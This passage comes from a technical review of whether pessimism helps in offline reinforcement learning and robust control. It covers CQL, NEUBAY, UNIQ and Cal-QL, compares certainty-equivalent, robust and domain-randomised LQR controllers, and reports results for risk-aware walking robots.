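and the comparison policy can be any policy under consideration. This weaker requirement is called single-policy coverage. If the data cover the best policy well, the pessimist comes close to the best policy. If they cover only a decent one, the pessimist does almost as well as the decent one or better.

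The difference can be very large. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, so there are about a million sequences. If half the recorded runs follow one good sequence, its C is at most 2. But however the runs were collected, some sequence has a C of at least a million, because the runs are divided among all the sequences. The number of runs needed for a given guarantee is proportional to C.

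A learner usually can't calculate C, because it depends on how the environment responds to a policy nobody has tried. Jiang and Xie describe a method that avoids the calculation. For each policy, the learner keeps every value function that fits the data about as well as the true one should, and takes the lowest return they predict. It then picks the policy whose lowest predicted return is highest. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can represent the relevant value functions, which is hard to check for a large neural network.

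These are limits on how badly a learner can do, and a neutral learner may do much better than its limit. To explain why neutral learners did so badly in practice, Buckman and colleagues assume that in realistic tasks most policies are bad and the data contain little information about most of them. A neutral learner then has a huge number of chances to overrate a policy, and the one it picks is probably bad. With this assumption, the worst-case argument also gives a reason to expect pessimism to raise average returns.

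More pessimism isn't necessarily better. Buckman and colleagues' bound on the loss is lowest at α = 1, the maximum setting, but they say the best α generally lies between the extremes. The two claims are compatible because the bound allows for the largest errors the data permit, and typical errors are smaller.

### A tie in the worst case

Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules perform almost equally well in the worst case for bandits, which are problems with a single state and a choice among k options, even though the coverage results seem to make pessimism the right rule for recorded data. Xiao and colleagues showed that if the margin a rule adds or subtracts stays within a set limit, its expected loss on its worst problem is at most a constant multiple of √(log(k/δ) / n_min), where n_min is the number of recordings of the least-recorded option and δ is a small error probability. No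 rule can do much better on its own worst problem, so all three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

This is compatible with single-policy coverage because a worst-case analysis considers every possible problem, including those where the best option appears least often in the data and pessimism loses its advantage.

To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues added a criterion that accounts for each problem's difficulty. They divided the loss by the error a good statistician would make in estimating the best option's value if told which option was best. Suppose individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. If the best option has 10,000 recordings, the typical error is about 0.01, so a rule scores well only if its loss is similarly small. If it has only one recording, the typical error is about 1, so a rule can score well with a much larger loss.

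Pessimism does well by this measure. Its loss divided by the difficulty never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of recordings. For some datasets, the same ratio for the neutral and optimistic rules exceeds that bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

The way the criterion is defined partly favours pessimism, since it allows large losses on the problems where pessimism tends to suffer them. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of pessimism, which does well when the data contain enough information to predict the best option's value. Their simulations with 100 options suggest that this condition needn't hold exactly, because pessimism also beat both alternatives when the heavily recorded option was only the tenth best.

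The D4RL comparison largely met this condition. CQL averaged 71.7 and SAC 6.1 across the 18 datasets. Nine of these datasets contained expert behaviour, and only three came entirely from a random policy. On those three, CQL led by an average of 2.4 points.

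## When does pessimism lower returns in offline reinforcement learning?

Pessimism lowers returns when the best actions are rare or missing in the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high. The comparison of CQL with SAC could hardly reveal this drawback, because SAC so badly overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. A better baseline would control overestimation without penalizing uncertain actions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) built one, called NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*.

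### One known arm and one unknown arm

Ni and colleagues first tried the idea on a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls per run. The first arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. They trained an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting points, to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions were close together for the first arm and about ten times as spread out for the second.

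A pessimistic agent subtracts λ times this spread from each predicted reward. If λ is large enough, it pulls the first arm every time, however good the second one is. The Bayesian agent has no penalty and trains on every network's version of the bandit, remembering the rewards it has received so far in each run. Because the second arm is better in some versions and worse in others, it learns to try that arm briefly and then stay with whichever arm gives more reward.

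Trying the unknown arm can lose a little reward or gain a lot. An agent that pulls it ten times and then always picks the better arm collects about 47 over the run if the unknown arm's average reward is 0.2, and about 80 if it is 0.8. An agent that never tries it collects 50. In the experiment, the Bayesian agent likewise did slightly worse than the heavily penalised one when the second arm was worse, and much better when it was better.

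Most of this advantage comes from being able to switch arms. If the agent had to choose one arm for all 100 pulls, the unknown arm would be worth choosing only if its expected payment were above 0.5. And if a single bad pull could destroy the machine, even a brief trial could cause a large loss.

Ni and colleagues also compared the pessimistic and Bayesian approaches mathematically. For each plausible model of the environment, they divided its error on the actions a policy would take by its error on the recorded actions. The pessimist's guarantee depends on the largest such ratio, which is infinite if one plausible model fits the data perfectly but is wrong about the policy's actions. The Bayesian guarantee instead averages each kind of error across the plausible models before dividing, so its ratio can stay finite. They also proved that the Bayesian policy does better with some probability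 in a bandit they constructed. The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not establish how common they are.

### How NEUBAY learns without a penalty

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes worst-case planning as putting all the probability on the most adverse model, which can make the planner too pessimistic. NEUBAY instead maximises the average return over the plausible models. If the probabilities were right, this would give the highest possible average return, as in the Bayesian argument for one-shot choices.

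To approximate the posterior, Ni and colleagues train 128 networks to predict the next state and reward, keep the 100 most accurate and treat them as equally likely. They then train the agent on simulated runs, each of which starts from a recorded state and uses one randomly chosen network throughout. The agent isn't told which network is in use, so it has to infer this from the states and rewards it observes. Its policy therefore has a memory, which also lets it adapt to the real environment.

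Without a penalty, overestimation returns. NEUBAY limits it by making the imagined runs long. For a run of H steps, the target is

target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)r_(H−1) + γ^H × Q(final state and action).

The last term, the value function's estimate, is the most prone to overestimation because it may depend on an action that is not in the dataset. At a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 0.97 after 3 steps, 0.90 after 10 and 0.08 after 256. Long rollouts therefore rely more on predicted rewards and less on the value function.

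Small prediction errors accumulate over a long run, so NEUBAY rescales the networks' internal signals at every layer to stop the predicted states from growing without limit. It also ends a run as soon as the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Earlier model-based methods typically stopped after 1 to 20 steps, but many of NEUBAY's runs last hundreds.

Run length mattered more than anything else Ni and colleagues varied. NEUBAY scored 110.6 on data from the training history of a partly trained policy for Hopper, the one-legged robot. It scored 95.1 with every run fixed at 256 steps and 3.8 with every run fixed at 10.

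NEUBAY is still cautious in some ways. It ends a run where the models disagree, which keeps the agent from relying on their least trustworthy predictions. It also trains ten value estimators, uses the lower of two randomly chosen ones in each target, and mixes recorded data into the training. Ni and colleagues don't count these as "explicit conservatism", a term they reserve for pessimism deliberately added to offline learning. Their results are therefore evidence about penalties and worst-case planning, and don't show that an agent can do without any restraint at all.

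### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY as on par with the leading conservative methods, but its average was below the best of them on all four benchmarks, sometimes only slightly. On 12 D4RL datasets for simulated robots, it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best conservative method and 61.6 for CQL. On nine datasets from NeoRL, whose data contain less varied behaviour, it averaged 64.7 against 73.3. The gaps were wider on six robot-hand datasets (21.1 against 35.2) and six AntMaze datasets (about 29 against 65).

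These averages hide large differences in both directions:

| Task and source of the data | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---:|---:|
| Walking robot, random policy | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| Walking robot, partly trained policy | 106.4 | 95.5 |
| Robot hand with hammer, demonstrations and imitations | 14.4 | 5.0 |
| Hopper, training history | 110.6 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 54.2 | 110.8 |
| Robot hand with pen, human demonstrations | 20.8 | 103.2 |
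| Large maze, varied starting points | 0.5 | 60.2 |

NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets. Three of those leads were statistically significant, and three were smaller than one point.

Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by coverage and by the quality of the recorded behaviour to find out when NEUBAY does well. They counted it as successful on a dataset if its score was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. It succeeded on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

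The favourable result for moderate coverage is firmer than the one for low-quality data. One of the five low-quality successes was Hopper with random data, where NEUBAY averaged 24.5 and the leader 33.4. It counted as a success only because NEUBAY's scores varied so much between training runs that the two were statistically tied. The low-quality result also depends on how the datasets are classified. Five AntMaze datasets count as medium quality, although Ni and colleagues acknowledge that they could also be called low quality. NEUBAY succeeded on none of them, so moving them would change its low-quality record from 5 of 11 to 5 of 16.

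In the mazes, the agent gets no useful signal until it reaches the goal, and it often stayed near the start or ran into walls. Ni and colleagues attribute this to limited exploration and the difficulty of predicting the robot's contact with its surroundings over long runs. A neutral learner can only be as good as the models it averages over, and its models of these mazes were poor.

### Putting the penalty back

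NEUBAY differs from competing algorithms in many ways, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of pessimism. Ni and colleagues therefore also ran NEUBAY with a penalty, subtracting λ times the networks' disagreement from each imagined reward. They scaled the disagreement to average 1 over the recorded data.

| Data | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running robot, random policy | 37.0 | 32.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
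| Walking robot, random policy | 34.1 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Walking robot, NeoRL low-quality data | 43.9 | 45.7 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 54.2 | 105.8 | 74.0 | 64.8 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy and expert | 114.8 | 113.5 | 110.3 | 110.1 |
| Small maze, varied starting points | 74.4 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Average of 12 D4RL robot datasets | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
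| Average of 9 NeoRL datasets | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

A light penalty barely changed the D4RL average, while a heavy one lowered it by more than 20 points. Heavy penalties hurt most on low-quality data, consistent with the bandit result, and hurt little when the data included expert runs. But data quality only roughly predicts the effect, since the penalty nearly doubled the score on one Hopper dataset and helped on one of the low-quality datasets.

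The comparison somewhat favours λ = 0. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the learning rate and the share of real data without a penalty, based on final performance in the true environment. They kept these settings when they added a penalty, but other settings might have suited the penalised versions better. Picking the best λ for each dataset from the table would instead favour the penalised versions. In practice, no one could tune either version this way without testing in the true environment.

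Adaptation during a run seems to explain less of NEUBAY's performance than the bandit example would lead one to expect. When Ni and colleagues removed the agent's memory, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory was essential in the mazes, where the average over the four datasets on which the agent had any success fell from 43.2 to 1.3. For most of the walking and running tasks, averaging over models and using long runs seems to have been enough.

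### Does it matter how the penalty is distributed?

A uniform penalty leaves the ranking unchanged, so pessimism can lower returns only when the penalty varies. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) study one kind of variation and argue that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount for agents facing new situations.

The paper's example is a simulated two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which movements are right. An agent trained at four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, should therefore be able to reach the centre from any position if it learns this symmetry.

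The first theorem shows that pessimism can be arbitrarily strong without lowering the agent's performance in new positions, as long as the lowered values are the same for rotated versions of the same state and still rank a best action highest by a sufficient margin. The second theorem shows that mild pessimism that breaks this symmetry can lead to worse results than much stronger pessimism that preserves it. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks.

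Weltevrede and colleagues checked the theorems with ordinary networks, which they trained to reproduce lowered values for the four positions. They then tested the networks across the full range of rotations, where the best possible return was about 1:

| Largest reduction in value | Return with symmetric pessimism | Return with asymmetric pessimism |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
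| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

More pessimism actually helped in the symmetric case, probably because it widened the gap between the best action and the others.

These results are consistent with the bandit experiment. The theorems assume that the best action still ranks first in the training situations, whereas in the bandit a heavy penalty ranks a worse arm first. The theorems show that an agent can still generalise under strong pessimism, but not that such pessimism is harmless where it changes the ranking.

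In offline reinforcement learning, a pessimistic method's penalty depends on which situations and actions the data cover, and datasets rarely cover symmetric situations equally. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL, a conservative method that avoids evaluating actions absent from the data, on data from a single shoulder position. With expert data, the average return across rotations was 0.49. Adding copies of the data rotated by multiples of 90 degrees raised it to 0.94, and training the policy to give the same output for the original and rotated versions raised it to 0.98. With data from a poor policy, the corresponding returns were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85. Both remedies require the designer to know the symmetry in advance, and the experiments covered only one task.

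### Varying pessimism from state to state

If coverage varies across a dataset, it seems natural to be more cautious in some states than in others. Upadhyay (2026) tries this in *UNIQ*, which modifies IQL. In IQL, a setting τ determines how the value of a state depends on its recorded actions. At τ = 0.5 it is their average value, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. IQL uses the same τ everywhere. UNIQ calculates it separately for each state:

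u(s) = disagreement among value networks / typical size of large errors on held-out data

τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) × sigmoid(−β(u(s) − 1)).

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. τ(s) is close to its maximum where the networks agree and u(s) is small, but it falls towards its minimum where they disagree strongly, and the state's value moves closer to the average. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from the values used in its training targets.

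UNIQ scored 0.1 to 8.1 points higher than IQL's published results on each of the nine D4RL datasets tested, averaging 85.2 against 81.6. ReBRAC and EDAC, two conservative methods without UNIQ's state-by-state adjustment, averaged 89.7 and 92.9, although they need more memory.

The evidence that the adjustment itself caused the gain is weak. Upadhyay tested several fixed values of κ on four datasets and concluded that none suits them all. But on the two datasets whose individual scores the paper discusses, using no penalty (κ = 0) beat κ = 1, by 82.5 to 77.4 on one and by 58.1 to 13.7 on the other. The full method, with κ chosen separately for each dataset, averaged 59.4 over the four, barely above the 57.7 for κ = 0. These figures come from one training run per setting and are hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the full method averages 77.9 on the same four datasets. The clearest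 finding is that a heavy penalty can greatly reduce performance on data with varied behaviour. Users of UNIQ must still choose κ for each dataset.

### When the agent can go on learning

In offline-to-online training, developers first train the agent on recorded data, then let it improve by collecting its own. Pessimistic value estimates can cause a new problem in the second stage, even if they led to a good policy in the first.

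A recorded action might truly return 50 but have a pessimistic estimate of 10. If the agent tries a different action and gets 30, it switches to that action and its performance drops. It recovers only after trying the old action again and correcting the estimate. The pessimistic estimates ranked the recorded actions correctly, but they were too low to compare with real returns.

Calibrated Q-learning, or Cal-QL, introduced in 2023, addresses this by changing CQL's penalty. *FORCE* (2026), which uses Cal-QL to prepare robots for further training, gives the objective as

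squared error + α × [average of max(Q(s, a), Q^μ(s, a)) − average Q of recorded actions].

The first average is over actions the new policy would choose, and Q^μ is the value of the policy that collected the data. Once an estimate falls below Q^μ, reducing it further no longer reduces the penalty, so training stops lowering it. If Q^μ is 40 in the example, the recorded action keeps an estimate of about 40 and the agent doesn't switch to the action worth 30.

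Cal-QL only partly solved the problem. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) reports that agents can still lose some of what they learned offline when online training begins. It also describes a later method, WSRL, which smooths the transition by first gathering some experience with the pretrained policy, but depends on the quality of the offline data. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), further training with IQL lowered the policy's mean value in almost every case, while Cal-QL produced improvements more often. This shows that more experience doesn't automatically improve a policy that was first trained conservatively, but the methods differ in several respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

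Some newer methods keep the pretrained policy but no longer rely only on its value function. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function and prepares it for the online stage before the policy starts to change. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains the value function from scratch once the agent is online. In its tests on a task with three cubes, estimates from the offline value function stayed low throughout, while estimates from the new one rose quickly and had smaller errors.

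Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a new value function can't help much if the policy never tries the better actions. An action with almost no probability after offline training may be hard to recover later, even if a few trials would show that it is good. They recommend judging an offline policy partly by how well it can improve, which means leaving some probability on uncertain actions. They add that such a policy can still avoid serious risks while it learns.

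The best amount of pessimism also depends on whether the agent's online task matches the recorded one. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies trained from the same data with different balances between predicted return and uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the rewards and the way the environment responded. They found the same reversal in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality.

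Their method, HiP3, therefore postpones the choice. It trains a pool of policies offline, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, and once online it learns from the rewards which policy to use in each state. On both the original and the changed tasks, HiP3 had the highest average performance of the methods they tested. But it has to try policies in the real environment to choose between them, so it is unsuitable where even a few bad trials would be unacceptable.

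## Does a controller designed for the worst case do better on average?

Pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning lower the estimated values of individual actions. Control engineers often plan for the worst case instead, looking for one controller that works for every model that fits the data reasonably well. Whether this raises average performance depends largely on how much data they have. With little data, a controller designed for the single best-fitting model may fail to keep the machine stable, and a few such failures can outweigh many good results. With plenty of data, these failures disappear, and the worst-case design may perform worse than a less cautious one.

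### The linear quadratic regulator

Researchers usually compare these methods on a problem called the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The system has a state x, such as the position and speed of a cart, and the controller chooses an input u, such as the force from a motor. At each step,

next x = A x + B u + w,

where the matrices A and B describe how the system responds and w is a random disturbance. The controller uses feedback, which means that the input depends on the current state: u = Kx. The goal is to minimise the long-run average of

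xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

The first term penalizes distance from the target state, which is zero, and the second penalizes control effort. The matrices Q and R set the size of each penalty. An engineer who knows A and B can calculate the best K exactly.

If the state is a single number, the matrices are too, and the equation becomes

next x = (a + bk) x + w.

The system is stable if the closed-loop factor a + bk lies between −1 and 1, because the effect of each disturbance then dies away. If the factor is larger than 1, these effects grow without limit and the average cost is infinite.

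### Three designs from one estimate

In practice, engineers have to estimate A and B from experiments. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller from the same estimate.

Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact and uses the best K for it. Robust control picks the K with the best worst-case result over a confidence set, a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true system. Fujinami and colleagues measured this result by how far K's cost exceeds that of the ideal controller for each system. The usual measure is the cost itself, but theirs was easier to analyse. Domain randomisation picks the K with the lowest average cost over a range of plausible systems, for which Fujinami and colleagues used a uniform distribution over the same confidence set.

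Their simplest example has one state, with b = 1 and a true a of 1.05, so without control the state grows by 5% per step. Effort is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as deviation, so even the ideal controller corrects gently, multiplying the state by about 0.94 each step. Suppose the engineer estimates a as 1.01. Certainty equivalence then gives k = −0.0424. On the estimated model, this controller multiplies the state by 0.9676 each step, and the average cost is about 44. But on the true system the factor is 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so the effect of a disturbance doubles about every 92 steps and the average cost is infinite.

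Robust control avoids this failure for any confidence set that contains the true value and lies between 0.3 and 1.8. At least one controller stabilises every system in such a set and therefore has a finite worst-case cost, so robust control never selects a controller whose worst-case cost is infinite.

To compare all three designs, suppose that the confidence set runs from 0.96 to 1.06 and the disturbances have a variance of 1:

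| Design | k | Cost if a is 1.01 | Cost if a is 1.05 | Mean cost over the whole set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | 44 | infinite | infinite |
| Domain randomisation | −0.082 | 56 | 123 | 68.2 |
| Robust control | −0.088 | 58 | 117 | 68.8 |

If a is 1.05, the robust controller's cost is only 4% above the ideal controller's. If the estimate of 1.01 was right, its cost is a third higher than necessary. Domain randomisation has the lowest mean cost over the set because it minimises that mean, but robust control comes within 1% of it. Certainty equivalence has the highest mean cost, even though its controller is unstable for only about 18% of the set.

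### Why a few failures can dominate the mean

If one controller in a million is unstable, the mean long-run cost of all million is infinite. Real machines run for a limited time, so the cost is finite, but it can still be large. After 1,000 steps on the true system, the certainty-equivalent controller in the example has an expected squared state of about 250 million, compared with 16 on the estimated model. If only one controller in a thousand were this unstable, the mean would still be about 250,000. A real machine would hit something or reach the limits of its motors long before then, so in practice the mean depends on how often controllers fail and how bad each failure is.

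A median can hide these failures. *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design* (Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis, 2021) simulates a slightly unstable three-state system and compares certainty equivalence, a method that adds a penalty to promote stability, and a combination of the two. The table gives the median percentage by which each method's cost exceeded the ideal controller's.

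| Standard deviation of the noise | Trials stabilised by certainty equivalence | Certainty equivalence | Robust method | Combined method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.003% | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.26% | 0.74% | 0.60% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| 1 | 84% | 26% | 63% | 29% |

Certainty equivalence has a lower median than the robust method at every noise level. But the robust and combined methods stabilised the system in every trial, while certainty equivalence failed in 16% of trials at the highest noise level. A mean that included those failures would favour the robust method.

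At the highest noise level, the combined method was as reliable as the robust one, and its median cost was almost as low as that of certainty equivalence. Most of the robust method's extra cost at that noise level was therefore avoidable and came from the particular way it achieved stability. But at the lowest noise level, the combined method did no better than the robust one.

### How more data changes the comparison

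For several years, theoretical results suggested that robust control performed increasingly worse relative to certainty equivalence as data accumulated. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if the estimates of A and B are off by at most ε, the cost of certainty equivalence exceeds that of the ideal controller by at most a constant times ε². The bound then available for robust control, from earlier work by Dean and colleagues, was proportional to ε. The error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, so a hundred times as much data would cut the first bound by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10.

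The guarantee for certainty equivalence applies only when ε is much smaller than robust control requires. Mania and colleagues concluded that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate and that certainty equivalence is better once the model is accurate. They also explained why, in Dean and colleagues' simulations, a robust method that required only stability did better than a stricter one when errors were small. With an accurate model, the stability requirement no longer limited the choice of controller, so the method returned the certainty-equivalent one.

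Fujinami and colleagues revised this comparison by proving a tighter bound for their version of robust control, in which the extra cost also falls in proportion to 1/N. With enough data, the main term in the bound for certainty equivalence and domain randomisation is proportional to

(1/N) × trace(H F⁻¹),

and for robust control it is proportional to

(1/N) × d × ‖H F⁻¹‖.

Here F measures how much an experiment reveals about the unknown coefficients, H measures how much errors in them raise the cost, and d is the number of coefficients. The trace in the first formula adds up the contributions from all the sources of error, while the second formula multiplies the largest contribution by d. If three independent sources contribute 10, 1 and 1, the first formula gives 12 and the second gives 30. Robust control's guarantee is worse by a ratio that doesn't depend on the amount of data, whereas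 the older theory implied a ratio that grew with it.

As N grows, no method can improve on the first formula by more than a constant factor. The second formula is only an upper limit on robust control's extra cost, so it doesn't prove that robust control does worse. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that it does, because the method always guards against the most damaging error in the set.

Robust control's advantage is a shorter burn-in time, the number of experiments needed before the guarantee applies. For certainty equivalence, the burn-in time grows with P¹⁰, where P measures the cost of running the system under ideal control. For robust control, it grows with P⁴ or 1/r², whichever is larger, where r measures how far the coefficients can vary while one controller still stabilises every system. In the one-state example, P is about 112 and r is 0.75, so these factors are about 10²⁰ for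 certainty equivalence and 10⁸ for robust control. In practice, both methods need far less data than the guarantees require. If r is very small, robust control loses much or all of this advantage.

The theory doesn't explain why domain randomisation works well with little data. The theoretical burn-in time for domain randomisation grows with P¹¹, which is worse than for certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't rule out a controller that does well over most of the confidence set but very badly near the true system. They suspect that the real burn-in time lies between those of the other two methods.

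Their simulations support this. They used the same three-state system as Dörfler and colleagues, in which each state grows by about 1% per step without control. Domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised it after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did. With more data, domain randomisation's extra cost fell faster than robust control's and eventually matched certainty equivalence's.

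These results are medians over 500 random seeds, so they show typical performance but not the mean. The problem was also hard for certainty equivalence because control effort was weighted 1,000 times as heavily as deviation, which favours weak control that leaves the system close to instability. Dörfler and colleagues used the opposite weights, and certainty equivalence stabilised the system in most of their trials with only 20 recorded steps.

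Fujinami and colleagues did report means, over 100 seeds, for a second task, keeping a pendulum upright. The controller had to estimate the pendulum's mass and length and the strength of gravity. With little data, domain randomisation had a lower mean cost than certainty equivalence, and the gap closed as data accumulated. An inaccurate model can underestimate the effort needed to hold the pendulum up, whereas domain randomisation planned for 15 plausible pendulums at once.

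The penalty was fixed at 50 for every step on which the pendulum leaned more than 45 degrees, about 80 times the largest penalty for its angle within that limit. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on the penalty the researchers chose for a fall. They also didn't test robust control on the pendulum, so the experiment supports planning for a range of models but doesn't show that planning for the worst one raises average performance.

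### The cost of robustness when the model is right

When the engineer knows the system exactly and the disturbances are random, a robust design can match the ordinary LQR controller's average performance but not beat it. Lee, Zhang and colleagues calculated the size of the gap in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023). Their controllers guard against an imaginary adversary that adds the most harmful disturbances it can to the random ones. A parameter γ sets how heavily the adversary's disturbances are penalized, so a lower γ means a stronger adversary and a more cautious controller.

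They proved upper and lower bounds on the extra cost under ordinary random disturbances. For large γ, both are proportional to 1/γ⁴, so doubling γ divides them by about 16. The lower bound shows that the loss is real, which comparing upper bounds for robust control and certainty equivalence could not do.

The loss also depends on the machine. Its upper bound is larger when the system has poor controllability, meaning that the input has little influence over part of the state. Its lower bound is larger when disturbances can easily move the controlled system. In simulations, poor sensors also worsened the trade-off, and combining them with weak inputs made it severe. For example, when a controller used a camera to balance a pole, robustness lowered average performance more if the camera tracked a lower point on the pole, which revealed less about the pole's motion.

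Caution can't fully make up for poor sensors or scarce data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied systems whose state the controller can't observe directly. They proved a lower limit on the performance loss for any method, cautious or not, that turns recorded data into a linear controller. Under this limit, some systems that are fragile in robust control theory also need a great deal of data. The results suggest that certainty equivalence is as good as any method once data are plentiful. With less data, better sensors or experiments that target the most important coefficients may help more than a different design rule.

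### How wide should the range of models be?

A wide range may include systems that no single feedback rule of the form u = Kx can stabilise. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with b = 1 in which a is either 1.1 or −1.1. The first system is stable only if k is between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second only if k is between 0.1 and 2.1. These ranges don't overlap, so every k gives an infinite average cost over the pair. But a controller that remembers one step can stabilise both systems by setting the input to −0.21 times the previous state. Part of the apparent loss in performance from designing for a wide range may therefore come from using too simple a controller.

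Even when one k can stabilise every system, an algorithm can fail to find it. Fujinami and colleagues' 2025 algorithm calculated each update without the sampled systems that the current controller failed to stabilise. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) starts from a controller that stabilises every sampled system and limits each update so that the new controller does too.

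In robotics, domain randomisation usually means training a neural network in simulation while varying properties such as mass, friction and sensor noise. Its benefit may appear only on the physical robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without randomisation survived about equally well in simulation, but the physical robot vibrated strongly and fell immediately when it ran those trained without it.

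*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports simulated tests in which training on a narrow range of models often gave better results than training on a single model, when the test conditions were centred on that single model. Widening the range further could reduce the gain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives a likely reason: a policy trained on very different robots may favour actions that are safe on all of them, and so move too slowly or imprecisely on the robot it controls. The book recommends measuring the important properties as accurately as practical and randomising what remains uncertain.

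### Average and worst-case results on a walking robot

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, measured both average and worst-case performance. They trained four-legged robots in simulation to follow speed commands. The ordinary policy maximised average reward using PPO, a standard algorithm. Five cautious policies also maximised average reward, but had to keep the average of their worst runs above a moving threshold. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which also appears in distributionally robust optimisation. The most cautious policy averaged over the worst 5% of runs and the least cautious over the worst 75%. All six trained on flat ground with randomised joint settings and sensor noise, so the ordinary policy also had some protection against uncertainty.

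Zeng and Dixit then tested the policies in eight simulated settings that differed from training, with ten training seeds per policy. When the speed readings drifted or the joints responded late, the most cautious policy earned nearly twice the ordinary policy's reward, both on average and in the worst runs. More caution also improved both measures on rough ground and when something pushed the robot. A moderately cautious policy, trained on the worst 25% of runs, did best when friction varied or the sensor readings were out of date. The ordinary policy did best on a slope and with altered joint settings, which they describe as the conditions closest to training.

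They also tested three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot. Each cell gives the success rate, then the reward per second.

| Terrain | Most cautious (5%) | Moderately cautious (25%) | Ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat ground | 100%, 1.05 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55%, 0.95 | 70%, 1.32 | 30%, 1.18 |
| Artificial grass with hidden cones | 85%, 1.01 | 60%, 1.14 | 55%, 1.09 |

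On the ramp, moderate caution improved both measures, but the most cautious policy took such short steps that it sometimes failed to climb. On flat ground, where no policy failed, the ordinary one earned slightly more reward. These differences are uncertain because Zeng and Dixit report only 15 trials per policy on each terrain, and most of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 15. They also write that the ordinary policy had the highest reward rate on grass, although the moderately cautious one has a higher rate in their table.

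The grass results also depend on whether reward is averaged per second or per trial. The most cautious policy received the lowest reward per second but stayed upright for 77 seconds on average, compared with 64 for the ordinary policy and 59 for the moderately cautious one. Multiplying average reward rate by average survival time gives a rough total reward per trial of 78 for the most cautious policy, 70 for the ordinary one and 67 for the moderately cautious one.

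Since no policy was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot try all three and gradually favour the one that earned the most reward. It settled on the ordinary policy on flat ground and the moderately cautious one on the ramp, each within about two minutes. On grass, it ruled out the most cautious policy and kept switching between the other two. The robot chose by reward over short episodes, without giving extra weight to a lower risk of falling.

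## How much can hedging improve decisions made from a sample?

In control engineering, caution raises average performance mainly by preventing a few severe failures. Many decisions in business and finance carry no such danger. A shop that orders slightly too much stock, or an investor who holds slightly too much of one share, does only slightly worse as a result. Hedging improves the average less in these cases, and in most of them the improvement shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

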